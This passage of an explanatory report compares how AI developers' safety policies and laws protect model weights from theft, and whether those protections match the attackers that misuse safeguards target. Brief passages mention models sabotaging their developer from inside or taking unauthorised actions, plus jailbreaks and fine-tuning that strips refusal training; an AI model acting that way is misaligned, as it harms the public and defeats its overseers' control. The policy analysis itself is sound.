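Weight security is also a minor part of Anthropic's argument about novel weapons. Anthropic rated the risk from these weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty, because it thought Opus 4.6 was not capable enough to help much. But it had removed some training data to make the model less dangerous, and it acknowledged that a sophisticated attacker with the weights could plausibly reverse the effect by fine-tuning. Anthropic's tests may therefore understate what a thief could do with the model.

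For known weapons, Anthropic concluded that it had made the strong argument its recommendations call for, covering both product use and theft of model weights. It thought its rating of "very low but not negligible" would hold even if every developer had similar models and protections.

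## What have other developers and lawmakers required?

Eleven of the twelve company policies that METR compared in December 2025 had provisions on weight security. The exception was the policy of Naver, a South Korean company. All twelve covered safeguards on the finished product. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight did so for halting development.

The content varied much more than these counts suggest. NVIDIA promised to restrict the weights to essential staff at first and to follow rigorous security protocols. G42 planned a top security level that would withstand state-backed theft attempts. It would restrict deployment if it could not reach the necessary level of product safeguards, and pause further development if it could not reach the necessary level of security. Pausing development is a more logical response to inadequate security than restricting deployment, because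 a thief can steal the weights before the model is released.

METR's comparison is partly out of date because Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have since replaced the versions of their safety policies it covered, and OpenAI has said it is rewriting its own.

### OpenAI

In the passages that METR reproduces from the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a model at the High threshold needs security controls during development and safeguards before deployment. The security controls therefore come first, and they are required even if OpenAI never releases the model.

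OpenAI also has a High threshold for AI self-improvement, which a model reaches when it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an independent commentary, lists security controls as the only response to that threshold. The main worry about such a model is presumably that others might obtain it, so access through the product matters less here.

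OpenAI groups its controls for High models under six headings: threat modelling, layered defences, access management, secure development and suppliers, day-to-day operations, and auditing. The list is sensible, but OpenAI does not tie it to a level on RAND's scale or to a class of attacker the controls should stop. An outsider could therefore confirm that OpenAI has controls under each heading and still not know whether a criminal gang could steal the weights.

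OpenAI's 2025 framework does not define a standard for Critical models. It calls for the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had no Critical model at the time and expected to update the framework before it had one.

Astra was the first model for which OpenAI could no longer rule out Critical hacking ability. OpenAI announced this on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It was introducing stricter controls, including stronger protection and encryption of the weights, and pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. By the time OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on 18 August, it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training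 run was still on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August.

Whether this was the promised halt is debatable. OpenAI stopped only the work that fell short, so development slowed but did not stop. The company could argue that the new controls were the missing Critical standard and that each piece of work could resume once it met them, but it has described those controls only in general terms. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the rewrite was under way on 18 August, two weeks before Astra's release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* shows that on 28 September the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. Astra therefore seems to have been released under the 2025 text, with no published definition of Critical security.

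Most of the August changes were meant to contain models, following the intrusion into Hugging Face. OpenAI names two pathways to severe harm from a model like Astra: malicious people using it, and the model taking unauthorised actions itself. It does not list weight theft as a separate pathway. A thief could count as a malicious user, but the misuse protections OpenAI describes are refusals, classifiers and the detection of abusive accounts, which all address use of the model through OpenAI's products.

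Some of the containment measures would still hinder a thief. OpenAI now isolates the machines that run untrusted code, and has designed its networks so that breaking into one workload does not by itself open a path to the internet. A thief who had reached the weights would need such a path to get them out. OpenAI reports that the security work has been very expensive and has delayed its research, and a significant number of workloads were still paused in mid-August.

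In the opening summary of Astra's system card, OpenAI lists checkpoint encryption alongside stricter isolation, monitoring, and alignment tests that a model must pass before internal use. The section on internal deployment adds "enhanced access controls" but does not specify an attacker or give test results for the protection of the weights. OpenAI does publish test results for refusals. In one set of hacking-related jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

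### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, recommends a security level for each capability threshold and explains why that level is not higher or lower.

| The model can... | Recommended level | Why it needs protection | Why not more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | Defences against some of these weapons are hard to build, so a leak could be very damaging | The people it would help most are unlikely to be capable thieves |
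| Help enough with major cyberattacks to add severe harm | 2+ | Well-resourced states might want it | Automated defence and social adaptation could limit the damage |
| Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | 2+ | Large-scale manipulation could cause severe harm | The harm is slower, and society can defend itself |
| Substantially accelerate AI progress | 3 | A thief could use it to reach more powerful models | The speed-up comes from whole systems and workflows, so the weights alone are worth less |
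| Fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at similar cost | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon have far more dangerous AI | Not applicable: Google DeepMind accepts the cost to innovation |

Level 2+ is Google DeepMind's own addition to RAND's scale. It adds measures to SL2 against insiders and well-resourced outsiders without state backing, such as background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team, simulated attacks by skilled groups, and round-the-clock monitoring for intruders. The previous version of the framework recommended SL2 for weapons and hacking. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, counts the new level among the main improvements but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

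Google DeepMind adopts RAND's goals for each security level but not its list of concrete controls. A model at Google's level 3 may therefore lack some of the controls RAND lists for SL3.

The stated reason for all this is the one that Magic and G42 give: the safeguards may not survive the loss of the weights.

Google DeepMind's release rule requires it to judge both its product safeguards and its model weight security adequate before it releases a model above one of its misuse thresholds. Anthropic's old policy also required this. DeepMind's security condition also applies to further development, while its condition on misuse safeguards applies only to external release.

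However, a model can fall short of the recommended level if Google DeepMind "otherwise" judges its security adequate, for example because it matches what other companies give similar models. It can also fall short if the company decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Product safeguards and security also need different evidence. The company writes a safety case for its safeguards, while its security gets penetration tests and continual improvement. The safety case might therefore contain a thorough argument that jailbreaks are rare but nothing about how likely theft is.

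Google DeepMind writes that its security recommendations will be effective only if the whole field applies them, and will otherwise be "of limited social utility". It says the whole field must adopt SL4 for models that automate AI research. Anthropic makes a similar argument for leaving SL4 as a recommendation to the industry.

The argument is strongest when several companies have equally capable models, because a thief can target whichever company guards its weights worst. It is much weaker for a company with a clear lead, because that company's own security determines whether the capability can be stolen.

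The exception for matching other companies is also a problem. If every developer may match its rivals' security, none has to improve first, and a careless one can lower the standard for the rest.

### Meta and models it may publish

Meta has published the weights of many of its models, so its policy has to cover both theft and deliberate release. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced its earlier policy in April 2026, gives each model one of three ratings based on the danger it poses before any safeguards are applied. The rating determines which security measures Meta must have in place before it considers deployment.

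For a High model, Meta promises heightened access controls and protections to prevent theft or tampering. For a Critical model, it promises heightened access controls to prevent these only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable", so the promise is weakest for the most dangerous models. The 2025 version already had this qualification, but it also restricted access to a small number of experts for Critical models and to a core research team for High ones. The new table of ratings has neither restriction.

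Meta also changed its instruction for High models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and for Critical models from stopping development to developing with mitigations. The practical change may be smaller than it sounds, since the old policy also required Meta to reduce a High model's risk to moderate. Meta broadened the definitions at the same time, so a model no longer has to "uniquely enable" an attack to count, only contribute substantially to one. More models should therefore reach the High rating, and Meta can release them if it judges their safeguards effective.

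Meta chooses which attackers to consider in its tests based on how it plans to release the model. For a closed model, it considers people who try jailbreaks through an API. For an open-weight model, it also considers people who can train the model further. In that case, Meta will train the model on the dangerous subject to estimate how capable an attacker could make it. This resembles OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss. Meta requires the risk from a model rated High risk to be reduced to moderate or lower before release. Refusal training alone could hardly achieve this for an open-weight model, given how easily others have removed it.

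When Meta evaluates the safeguards on closed models, it considers the models' narrower availability and "the security measures in place to prevent unauthorized access". It does not require the tougher test for these models, although someone who stole their weights could train them too.

Meta is unusually direct about how security supports safeguards. It tests a closed model's safeguards against a weaker attacker partly because the model's security should keep stronger ones out. But it does not explain how good the security has to be to justify this, and it gives no figure for theft comparable to those it gives for safeguards. One illustrative safeguard criterion is that a model should respond safely to at least 80% of the requests in a test of dangerous biology, and to at least 40% under a range of typical jailbreaks.

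Meta can rate a model's chemical and biological risk as Critical if the model could help with an attack before full deployment, including through the theft of its weights. Meta also promises to describe its approach to weight security in the report it publishes with each frontier release, and to update that report if it later publishes the weights of a closed model.

### Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

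These three policies are shorter on the subject. The details here come from the versions that METR compared in December 2025.

Microsoft calls security the first priority of its framework. It protects high-risk models against most cybercrime groups and insiders. It encrypts the weights, limits access mainly to core research, safety and security teams, and simulates thefts. For critical-risk models, Microsoft says security practices still need to mature. It expects to need tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on the bandwidth between the weights and the outside world, which resemble measures in RAND's higher security levels. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it identifies a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce.

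Once a model crosses a threshold, Amazon adds both safeguards and security measures, and it will not deploy the model unless together they reduce the risk appropriately. Its policy describes the potential thief only as "a malicious actor".

xAI is clearer about the attacker. It states that its security is already sufficient to stop a motivated thief without state backing from stealing critical information about its models. But it treats this as a fact about the company and does not make it a condition for release. The release criteria that METR quotes are answering fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and being dishonest less than half the time on a particular test. A model could meet both while its weights sat on a poorly protected server.

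### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies to provide adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful general-purpose models. The accompanying code of practice is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies. Companies that do not sign must still meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

Under the code's safety and security chapter, signatories commit to protecting their models and physical infrastructure throughout a model's life, well enough that the risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft are acceptable. Each signatory sets its own security goal and is not required to meet a particular RAND level. The goal must name the attackers it covers, including insiders and outsiders without state backing.

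Another measure connects security to release. Signatories may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks, meaning its large-scale dangers to society, are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must make them acceptable before proceeding. Because the commitment on theft refers to the same standard of acceptability, a company with weak security should in principle fail this test even if its classifiers are excellent.

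That is fairly close to the two-route formula, but the code contains no rule that a safeguard counts only while the weights are secure, and each signatory defines its own risk tiers. A signatory could therefore set a modest security goal, assume it is sufficient, and conclude that the total risk is acceptable.

The code also requires safeguards to withstand attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". A developer that plans to publish the weights would have to consider fine-tuning, but one that keeps them private might argue that it need not. That would leave the same gap as in Meta's tests unless the company's security is good.

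### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 works mainly through disclosure. Large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a framework describing how they handle catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the cybersecurity practices that protect "unreleased model weights" from modification or transfer by "internal or external parties".

The law therefore refers to both insiders and outsiders but does not distinguish an employee acting on impulse from a foreign intelligence service. It sets no minimum level of protection. The word "unreleased" is slightly ambiguous. It presumably means weights that the company has not published, including those of a closed product with millions of customers, but someone could read it as covering only models that are not yet on the market.

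Two other provisions are relevant to theft. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers storing a model as well as developing, using and deploying it, so it can apply to a dangerous model that a company never releases. Developers must also explain how they review whether their protections are adequate when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. Neither provision requires good security before a developer releases a model or relies on a safeguard. A developer could apparently comply by publishing and following a framework that treats security and safeguards separately.

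OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers to secure the systems they control. The proposal also covers services that host and run models, and some of these services hold copies of the weights.

### Which promises are binding?

The table treats the EU code as a commitment because companies choose whether to sign it, although the duty behind it is law.

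| Policy or law | Level or attacker named | When security is due | Does missing security block release? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | None; six kinds of practice | During development | In principle, but OpenAI's leadership can accept the remaining risk | Company commitment |
| OpenAI, Critical | None published | During development | The 2025 text halts development until OpenAI specifies a standard | Company commitment |
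| Google DeepMind, misuse | Level 2+: insiders and well-resourced non-state outsiders | Before further development or deployment | Yes, unless the company judges lower security adequate | Level recommended; commitment to apply it or justify less |
| Google DeepMind, AI research | Level 3 for acceleration, 4 for automation | Before further development or deployment | Same exceptions; level 4 is for the whole field to adopt | Level recommended; commitment to apply it or justify less |
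| Meta, High | Internal and external attackers | Before deployment | Yes | Company commitment |
| Meta, Critical | Internal and external attackers, as far as practicable | Before further development | Yes, but the required security is limited to what is practicable | Company commitment |
| Microsoft, high risk | Most cybercrime groups and insiders | Once Microsoft rates the model high-risk | Yes, if Microsoft cannot sufficiently reduce the risk | Company commitment |
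| Amazon | "A malicious actor" | Once the model crosses a threshold | Yes, if safeguards and security together are not enough | Company commitment |
| xAI | Motivated non-state thieves | Already in place, according to xAI | Not among the release criteria METR quotes | Company statement |
| EU code of practice | Chosen by each signatory; must include non-state outsiders and insiders | Throughout the model's life | Yes, if the risk from theft is unacceptable | Voluntary commitment; the AI Act's duty of adequate cybersecurity is binding |
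| California's SB 53 | Internal or external parties | No deadline tied to capability | No | Binding duty to publish a framework and follow it |

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes under the law, so the state can enforce the promises in that framework. A promise to reach SL3 before training continues would be fairly easy to check, but it would be very hard to break a promise to do what is "commercially practicable", or to reach a given level unless the company finds its existing security adequate. The law therefore gives companies some reason to keep their security promises vague or leave them out.

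In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, separate from its Preparedness Framework, which explains how its practices fit California's SB 53 and the EU code. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of OpenAI's approach and includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. If SB 53 applies only to the governance framework, any security promise made only in the Preparedness Framework may still be voluntary.

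## Do the security levels match the adversaries the safeguards are meant to stop?

A developer that relies on its safeguards has to keep the weights from the people those safeguards are meant to stop, and from anyone who might give them a copy. For known biological weapons, security against criminals provides much of this protection, because most of the people the classifiers target lack the skill to steal weights. It provides much less for cyberattacks and automated AI research, where the users of concern include states, which are also the most capable thieves.

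The table concentrates on Anthropic, which has named the attackers on both sides in the most detail.

| Threat | Feared users | Thieves the security aims to stop | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Individuals and small groups with basic technical training | Anthropic: most attackers without state backing, and employees who cannot get access to systems that process the weights. Google DeepMind: insiders and well-resourced outsiders without state backing | **Small** for direct theft; **open** to copies that a state or a well-placed insider passes on |
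| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Teams with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs, possibly including secret state programmes | Anthropic: the same as for known weapons, though it recommends roughly SL4 to the industry | **Medium**: state programmes, and teams that can recruit a well-placed insider |
| Cyberattack | Criminals and states | Anthropic: the same again, with no threshold for hacking. Google DeepMind: nobody with state backing. OpenAI: no attackers named | **Large**: states |
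| Automated AI research | Anyone who could cause a catastrophe with it, including leading states and a developer's own executives | Anthropic: the same again, though it recommends roughly SL4 to the industry. Google DeepMind: level 3 for models that speed up research, level 4 for full automation | **Largest**: states that target the company now, and their top-priority operations even at SL4 |

### The case for a deliberate mismatch

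For known weapons, there is a good argument for not requiring security to stop every thief. Anthropic worries about people who want to kill on a large scale but lack the skill, and it expects them to need dozens of answers from a model over weeks or months. Someone who needs that much help with laboratory work probably couldn't break into an AI company. An intelligence service might be able to, but its government can hire virologists, so the model would add little to the harm that government could already do.

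Anthropic used this reasoning to exclude states that target it, and a few groups with similar resources, from the attackers that ASL-3 security is meant to stop. It wrote that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these groups' ability to do harm. Google DeepMind gives a similar reason for stopping at security level 2+.

The argument also depends on the money and effort needed for security against state attackers, which would slow research and take years to build. If that security would prevent very little harm from known weapons, the same resources could do more good if spent on better classifiers.

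On this view, a theft leads to a catastrophe only if the weights get from someone who can steal them to someone who needs them. The argument therefore depends on an accurate estimate of how often that would happen.

### Why Anthropic excluded more insiders

Anthropic's exclusion of insiders depends on the same estimate. Until 14 May 2025, the ASL-3 security standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". That day, in what it called a minor revision, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders, meaning anyone who has, or can request, access to systems that process the weights.

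The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasons. The feared bioweapons scenarios involve many people having access to an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. Relatively few employees might be able to steal the weights, so they do not significantly affect this risk. For models that can do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, the main danger was that the models would sabotage the company from inside, which does not generally depend on theft.

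AI Lab Watch, a newsletter that scrutinises AI companies' safety plans, suspects instead that Anthropic changed the standard because it was about to need it for Claude Opus 4 and presumably could not meet the old version. The timing fits this but does not prove it, and Anthropic's reasons could be sound even if the deadline prompted the change. When it activated ASL-3 later that month, Anthropic said it would keep improving its protections against more sophisticated insiders.

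### Few insiders can still be a large risk

A leak takes only one person, so a small number of insiders is reassuring only if each is very unlikely to leak. If each excluded insider has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the annual chance that at least one does is about 0.5% with 50 such people and about 26% with 3,000.

People debating the policy online have made guesses across that whole range. One reason is that Anthropic also serves its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the policy's wording is ambiguous about those companies' staff. ASL-3 covers corporate spies but not sophisticated insiders, and an engineer at a cloud company who copied the weights for an employer could count as either.

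AI Lab Watch adds that many outside attackers can hack an insider. A criminal gang that takes over the laptop of an employee with access to the weights gets some of that employee's access. If Anthropic's controls cannot stop the employee, they may not stop the gang either, although ASL-3 is supposed to cover criminal gangs.

Two-person approval is the best answer to both objections. An insider or a gang with one hijacked account still needs a second employee to approve the request, which should make a leak much less likely than calculated. Anthropic does have controls against these insiders, but it doesn't claim that the controls are good enough to stop them.

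### Jailbreaks and leaks compared

An insider who posts the weights online gives everyone access at once, as happened in 2023 with a model Meta had shared with researchers. Anthropic could accept this and still be right that jailbreaks are the bigger danger, since its claim is about which danger is more likely.

One way to compare jailbreaks with leaks of the model's weights is to count the days on which anyone can use the model without working safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 forecast allowed for public jailbreaks on up to 10% to 20% of days, and the lower figure is about 36 days a year. A leaked model stays available for as long as it is worth using, which might be three years, so each year with a 1% chance of a leak adds about 11 expected days. On these numbers, Anthropic was right to worry more about jailbreaks.

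But the classifiers have since done better than Anthropic predicted. If public jailbreaks are available on only 1% of days, that is fewer than four days a year, and the 1% leak becomes the bigger problem. The case for excluding insiders is therefore weaker now than when Anthropic made it.

Counting days also understates the danger of a leak. A weapons project takes months, so a jailbreak that works for only a week may be of little use, while a leaked model would be available throughout. However, an attacker can use a jailbreak from a laptop, while running a leaked frontier model requires a rack of expensive chips unless somebody else hosts it.

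In the largest known lapse so far, Anthropic's biology classifiers were off for eleven months for about 50,000 contractors, whom outside vendors had vetted. No jailbreak or theft was involved. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic's admission that many vendors could not have screened out "even CB-1 threat actors", apparently the people it fears in connection with known weapons. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. This supports Anthropic's view that many people are more likely to get unguarded access through the product than through a theft. It also shows that people with legitimate access can weaken the safeguards on a large scale without meaning to.

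### What a state might do with a stolen copy

Leaving states out is safe for known weapons only if a state that steals the weights keeps them to itself. It would have good reasons to do so, because publishing them would reveal the theft, help the developer find out how it happened, and give the model to the state's enemies and to terrorists who might attack it. A state that had spent millions of dollars on the theft would presumably rather use the model quietly, for intelligence work or to help its own AI companies.

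Some states might publish the weights they steal. A state far behind in AI could decide that it was better for everyone to have the model than for one American company to control it, or it might want to embarrass the company. It could also give copies to an ally or to an armed group it supports. These cases seem unlikely, but a careless transfer would be enough to put the weights within reach of the people the safeguards are meant to stop.

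A state that stole a model could also have its own copy stolen or leaked. In 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely believed to have come from the US National Security Agency. Other attackers used one of them, EternalBlue, in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, which disrupted hospitals, shipping and factories. The agency had strong reasons to keep its tools secret and was much better at security than most organisations. A stolen model would be harder to smuggle out than a small program, but more people would probably need to use it, and every team with a copy could leak it.

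Suppose that a state has a 20% chance of stealing a model's weights in any year, and that once it has them, there is a 5% chance each year that its copy becomes public. If thefts happen at the start of the year, the chance of a public leak by this route is about 5% over three years. A 1% yearly chance of an insider publishing the weights directly adds up to about 3% over the same period. If the state guards its copy well enough to cut the yearly chance of a leak from 5% to 1%, the three-year chance of a leak through the state falls to about 1%, but the developer has no control over how well the state guards it.

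A state might also pass the weights to a domestic AI company. That company could train its own model on the stolen model's outputs and publish the result, which would spread some of the abilities without anyone releasing the original files. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic accuses Chinese developers, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models. Both companies publish weights. The accusation does not involve stolen weights, but it suggests that Anthropic expects competitors to use its models in this way when they can.

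Anthropic's stated reason for leaving states out covers only what the thief would do with the model. Before it can leave them out, Anthropic also needs an estimate of how often stolen weights would spread. This doesn't show that state theft is a more likely source of bioweapons than jailbreaks.

### Could a terrorist group buy a copy and run it?

Running a stolen copy would be expensive for an individual but affordable for a small group with some money. Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte". A two-terabyte model would need at least 25 of Nvidia's H100 chips to hold the weights, so a group might rent four servers with eight chips each. At very roughly $3 an hour per chip, running them two hours a day for 60 days would cost about $11,500. Leaving them on for a month would cost nearly $70,000. Storing the weights less precisely could halve these costs.

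The group would also need someone who could set up a model across several servers, which many of the people the classifiers target could not do. A cloud provider might ask the group to identify itself, but it would have no easy way to recognise stolen weights in a customer's files, especially if the customer had altered them.

Finding a seller looks harder. A thief who wants money would do better selling to rival companies or intelligence services, which can pay more and attract less attention from the police than a terrorist group. The terrorist group would also have to trust that the seller was not an undercover agent.

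Anthropic makes a similar argument about jailbreaks on the black market. It thinks such sales are unlikely because a seller would have to find customers who wouldn't report the jailbreak, even for the reward Anthropic pays, and each purchase would add to the buyer's risk of detection. The argument is weaker for weights in one respect, because a stolen model still works after Anthropic finds out, so the seller can keep selling it. A jailbreak seller has to avoid every customer who might talk, since Anthropic can fix the jailbreak once it hears about it.

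A private sale to terrorists therefore seems the least likely way for a theft to lead to an attack. More plausibly, somebody posts the weights publicly, or hosts the model and sells cheap access to it. A host with 32 chips could serve many customers, who would need no more skill than it takes to use an ordinary chatbot.

### Novel weapons

The argument for leaving out state attackers starts to fail with novel weapons. There, the concern is well-funded teams that lack only a world-class specialist. One such team could do enormous harm with a single copy of the weights, so the number of people with access to a model without safeguards, which was central to the May 2025 reasoning, matters much less.

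Some of these teams may work for states. Anthropic said in its February 2026 Risk Report that it was focused on moderately well-resourced weapons programmes. It noted that such programmes are illegal but said there is credible evidence of secret ones, citing a US State Department report on compliance with arms control treaties. ASL-3 security does not cover a state that specifically targets Anthropic, so it leaves out some of the same people Anthropic fears as users.

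The security levels match private teams more closely. A programme with a few million dollars would have to spend most of it on laboratories, so it could probably afford an OC3 operation but not an OC4 one. It could also try to bribe an insider, and Anthropic does not claim it can stop the best-placed insiders.

This gap mattered little in February, because Anthropic based its low risk rating on the model's limited abilities and relied very little on its safeguards. Anthropic had not yet extended its strong classifiers to cover novel weapons, partly because blocking the relevant requests could hold back useful medical research. It has since promised to extend them to the most likely routes to such weapons. If future models are capable enough that a low rating depends on those protections, the rating will also depend on keeping the weights from state programmes.

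### Cyberattack

Each step in the argument for known weapons fails for hacking. Even a state with excellent hackers can gain a lot from a model that finds and exploits software flaws. A middling state might gain more, because the model could supply skills it cannot hire. An attack also doesn't require many users, since one group with one copy can attack thousands of companies.

States are already among the adversaries that the product safeguards have to stop. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, surveillance and biological misuse. According to The Next Web, the cases had ties to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. Anthropic can block state hackers' requests and ban them when they use Claude through an account, but not when they run the model from stolen weights.

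Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview in the hope of preventing a wave of attacks on banks, power grids, hospitals and water systems (Fortune, 2026). This kept criminals and states from using the model as customers, but it did not make the weights harder for a state to steal.

Anthropic has no security standard for hacking. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* points out that the company's policy has no threshold for offensive hacking and that its latest risk assessment has no chapter on it, even though hacking influenced many other parts of that assessment. The weights of Anthropic's best hacking models are under ASL-3 security because of the biological knowledge they contain, so Anthropic protects them to a standard that it justified by considering people who want to make known weapons.

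Mowshowitz finds it odd to leave hacking out of the core threats, but acknowledges the argument that a cyberattack may not be catastrophic enough by itself. If so, a state might steal a model capable of hacking and do great damage with it without causing a catastrophe by Anthropic's definition, which would explain the missing threshold. But Anthropic relies on its safeguards against hacking when it decides what to release, so it needs to know who can avoid them, whether or not it calls the harm catastrophic.

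For its hacking threshold, Google DeepMind names well-resourced states as possible thieves but recommends security level 2+, which is not meant to stop them. OpenAI says it has strengthened the protection of Astra's weights in response to the model's hacking ability, but it has not named the attackers this protection should stop, so nobody outside the company can judge whether the protection matches the threat.

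A stolen hacking model becomes less useful as defenders fix the flaws it can find. Giving defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, therefore reduces the danger from a stolen copy as well as from the product. For this to work, the weights have to stay secret until defenders have made their fixes. Security against states is therefore most valuable in the first months of a model's life, and a state that steals the weights during training gets its own head start.

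### Models that speed up AI research

The largest disagreement is about models that could automate much of AI research. Anthropic's February report treats such automation as the highest-stakes threat because it could permanently shift the balance of power between countries. Those who might steal these models include the world's most capable intelligence agencies.

AI Lab Watch calls planned security of SL3 to SL4 "very inadequate" for AI that makes a company's employees ten times faster. It guesses that such AI would roughly triple the speed of AI progress, because computing power limits progress more than labour does. It was writing about earlier versions of the companies' policies, but its argument still applies to the levels that Google DeepMind and Anthropic recommend.

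Suppose a company with a model like that is a year ahead of its nearest rival. It could pause development for eight months of safety work, make a normal year's progress in the remaining four, and still be a year ahead. But if the rival steals the model on the first day, it can make three years' progress that year, provided it has enough chips. The company would then finish two years behind, and knowing this in advance would put it under great pressure to skip the safety work.

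AI Lab Watch and the draft SL5 standard therefore both call for companies to build the option of SL5 now, because companies could not put it in place quickly later. Some participants in the forum debate go further. They argue that once AI speeds up research this much, a company would soon have to protect its training methods as strongly as its weights. It would also have to stop spies from using the model on the company's own computers, since a spy who can do that does not need to copy anything.

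Anthropic recognises part of this problem. It recommends that the industry account for internal tools, which have fewer restrictions than the public product, and for employees with the highest levels of access. This differs greatly from its position in May 2025, when it excluded sophisticated insiders partly because, it reasoned, the danger from research models did not generally depend on theft. The two positions are consistent only if the earlier one applied to much weaker models.

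Anthropic recommends that a developer show that nobody, including people backed by "top-tier states", could cause a catastrophe with a stolen copy of its model, and suggests that this would take roughly SL4. But on RAND's scale, SL4 is not meant to stop the few operations those states care about most, and a model that could change the balance of power would be an obvious target for one of those. Anthropic argues that the required security depends on which attackers remain outside a credible set of shared rules. SL4 might be enough if the leading states had joined such a set of rules, but none exists, so the recommended level currently looks too low for the goal.

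The danger may also arrive before a model reaches Anthropic's threshold for automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objects that Anthropic's February argument overlooks the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before it is fully automated. Anthropic, quoted in Axios, admits that its most concrete tests of research ability no longer detect improvements, which makes it less confident in its assessment of the unreleased Model 2. A state could want that model even if it cannot fully automate research.

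### Misuse and the loss of a lead

Much of AI Lab Watch's argument concerns a developer losing its lead over less careful rivals. This may be the most important reason to protect a research model, but it has little bearing on how much to rely on misuse safeguards. Anthropic's classifiers are meant to stop customers from using its models to make weapons or attack computers, not to preserve its lead, so losing that lead does not make them less effective than Anthropic had assumed. The two-route formula also leaves this harm out because it counts only the catastrophes that people cause with the model.

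A theft undermines the safeguards when the thief uses the stolen model for something they would have blocked, such as designing a pathogen or planning an attack on a power grid. The thief could also do this indirectly, by using a stolen research model to build a more capable model without safeguards and then using that one for weapons work. Anthropic warns that faster AI research could make all the other threats develop very quickly. A developer should count this indirect harm as misuse even though the stolen model did not give the dangerous answers itself.

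Model theft can end a developer's lead or enable misuse, and these two harms support different arguments. If a rival steals a model and trains a safer successor, the developer loses its lead but no catastrophe follows. A state that steals a hacking model and uses it has defeated the safeguards, even if the developer stays a year ahead in everything else. The case for SL5 is strongest when both harms count, but only misuse justifies giving classifiers less credit, and hacking is the clearest example for now.

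### What one company can do about states

The usual reply is that no company can yet make itself secure against a determined state. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company says it believes that no frontier developer, including itself, is that secure. RAND reached the same conclusion about SL5 in 2024.

AI Lab Watch accepts most of this. It expects SL5 to slow development so much that a company adopting it alone would become less competitive. It also points out that outsiders cannot see how good a company's security is, and that the company could not easily prove it. Each developer will therefore suspect the others of skimping on security, which makes an agreement harder to reach. It asks, more modestly, that companies say what security they would consider appropriate if competition were not a problem, and admit when they fall short. Anthropic's separate list of recommendations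 for the industry now does something like this, though it stops at SL4.

Some in the forum debate are more pessimistic. They argue that even SL5 would fail against a state that made the theft a top priority, and that any security strong enough to succeed would in practice shut the company down, leaving a less careful developer to take its place at the frontier. If they are right, the effort would be better spent on limiting the damage after a theft. But this view wrongly treats security as all or nothing. Making a theft take two years instead of two months would give defenders time to fix software and leave the thief with an older model.

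The reply convincingly defends any one company against the charge of negligence. It does not justify relying on safeguards, because a state is no less likely to have the weights just because the company cannot stop it. If anything, a developer that admits it cannot stop an attacker should assume in its risk assessment that the attacker may already have a copy without safeguards.

For hacking, that would mean assessing criminals and states separately. Anthropic could still count its classifiers as protection against most criminals, since ASL-3 security is supposed to keep them from stealing the weights. Against a state that targets the company, it could count only measures that still work after a theft, such as fixes that defenders have already made to software flaws. Separate assessments would probably put the risk from states higher than a single overall rating does, and would show how much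 the case for release depends on no state having chosen to steal the model.

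## How well are the weights protected in practice, and who checks?

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders. The newspaper cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to its requests for comment.

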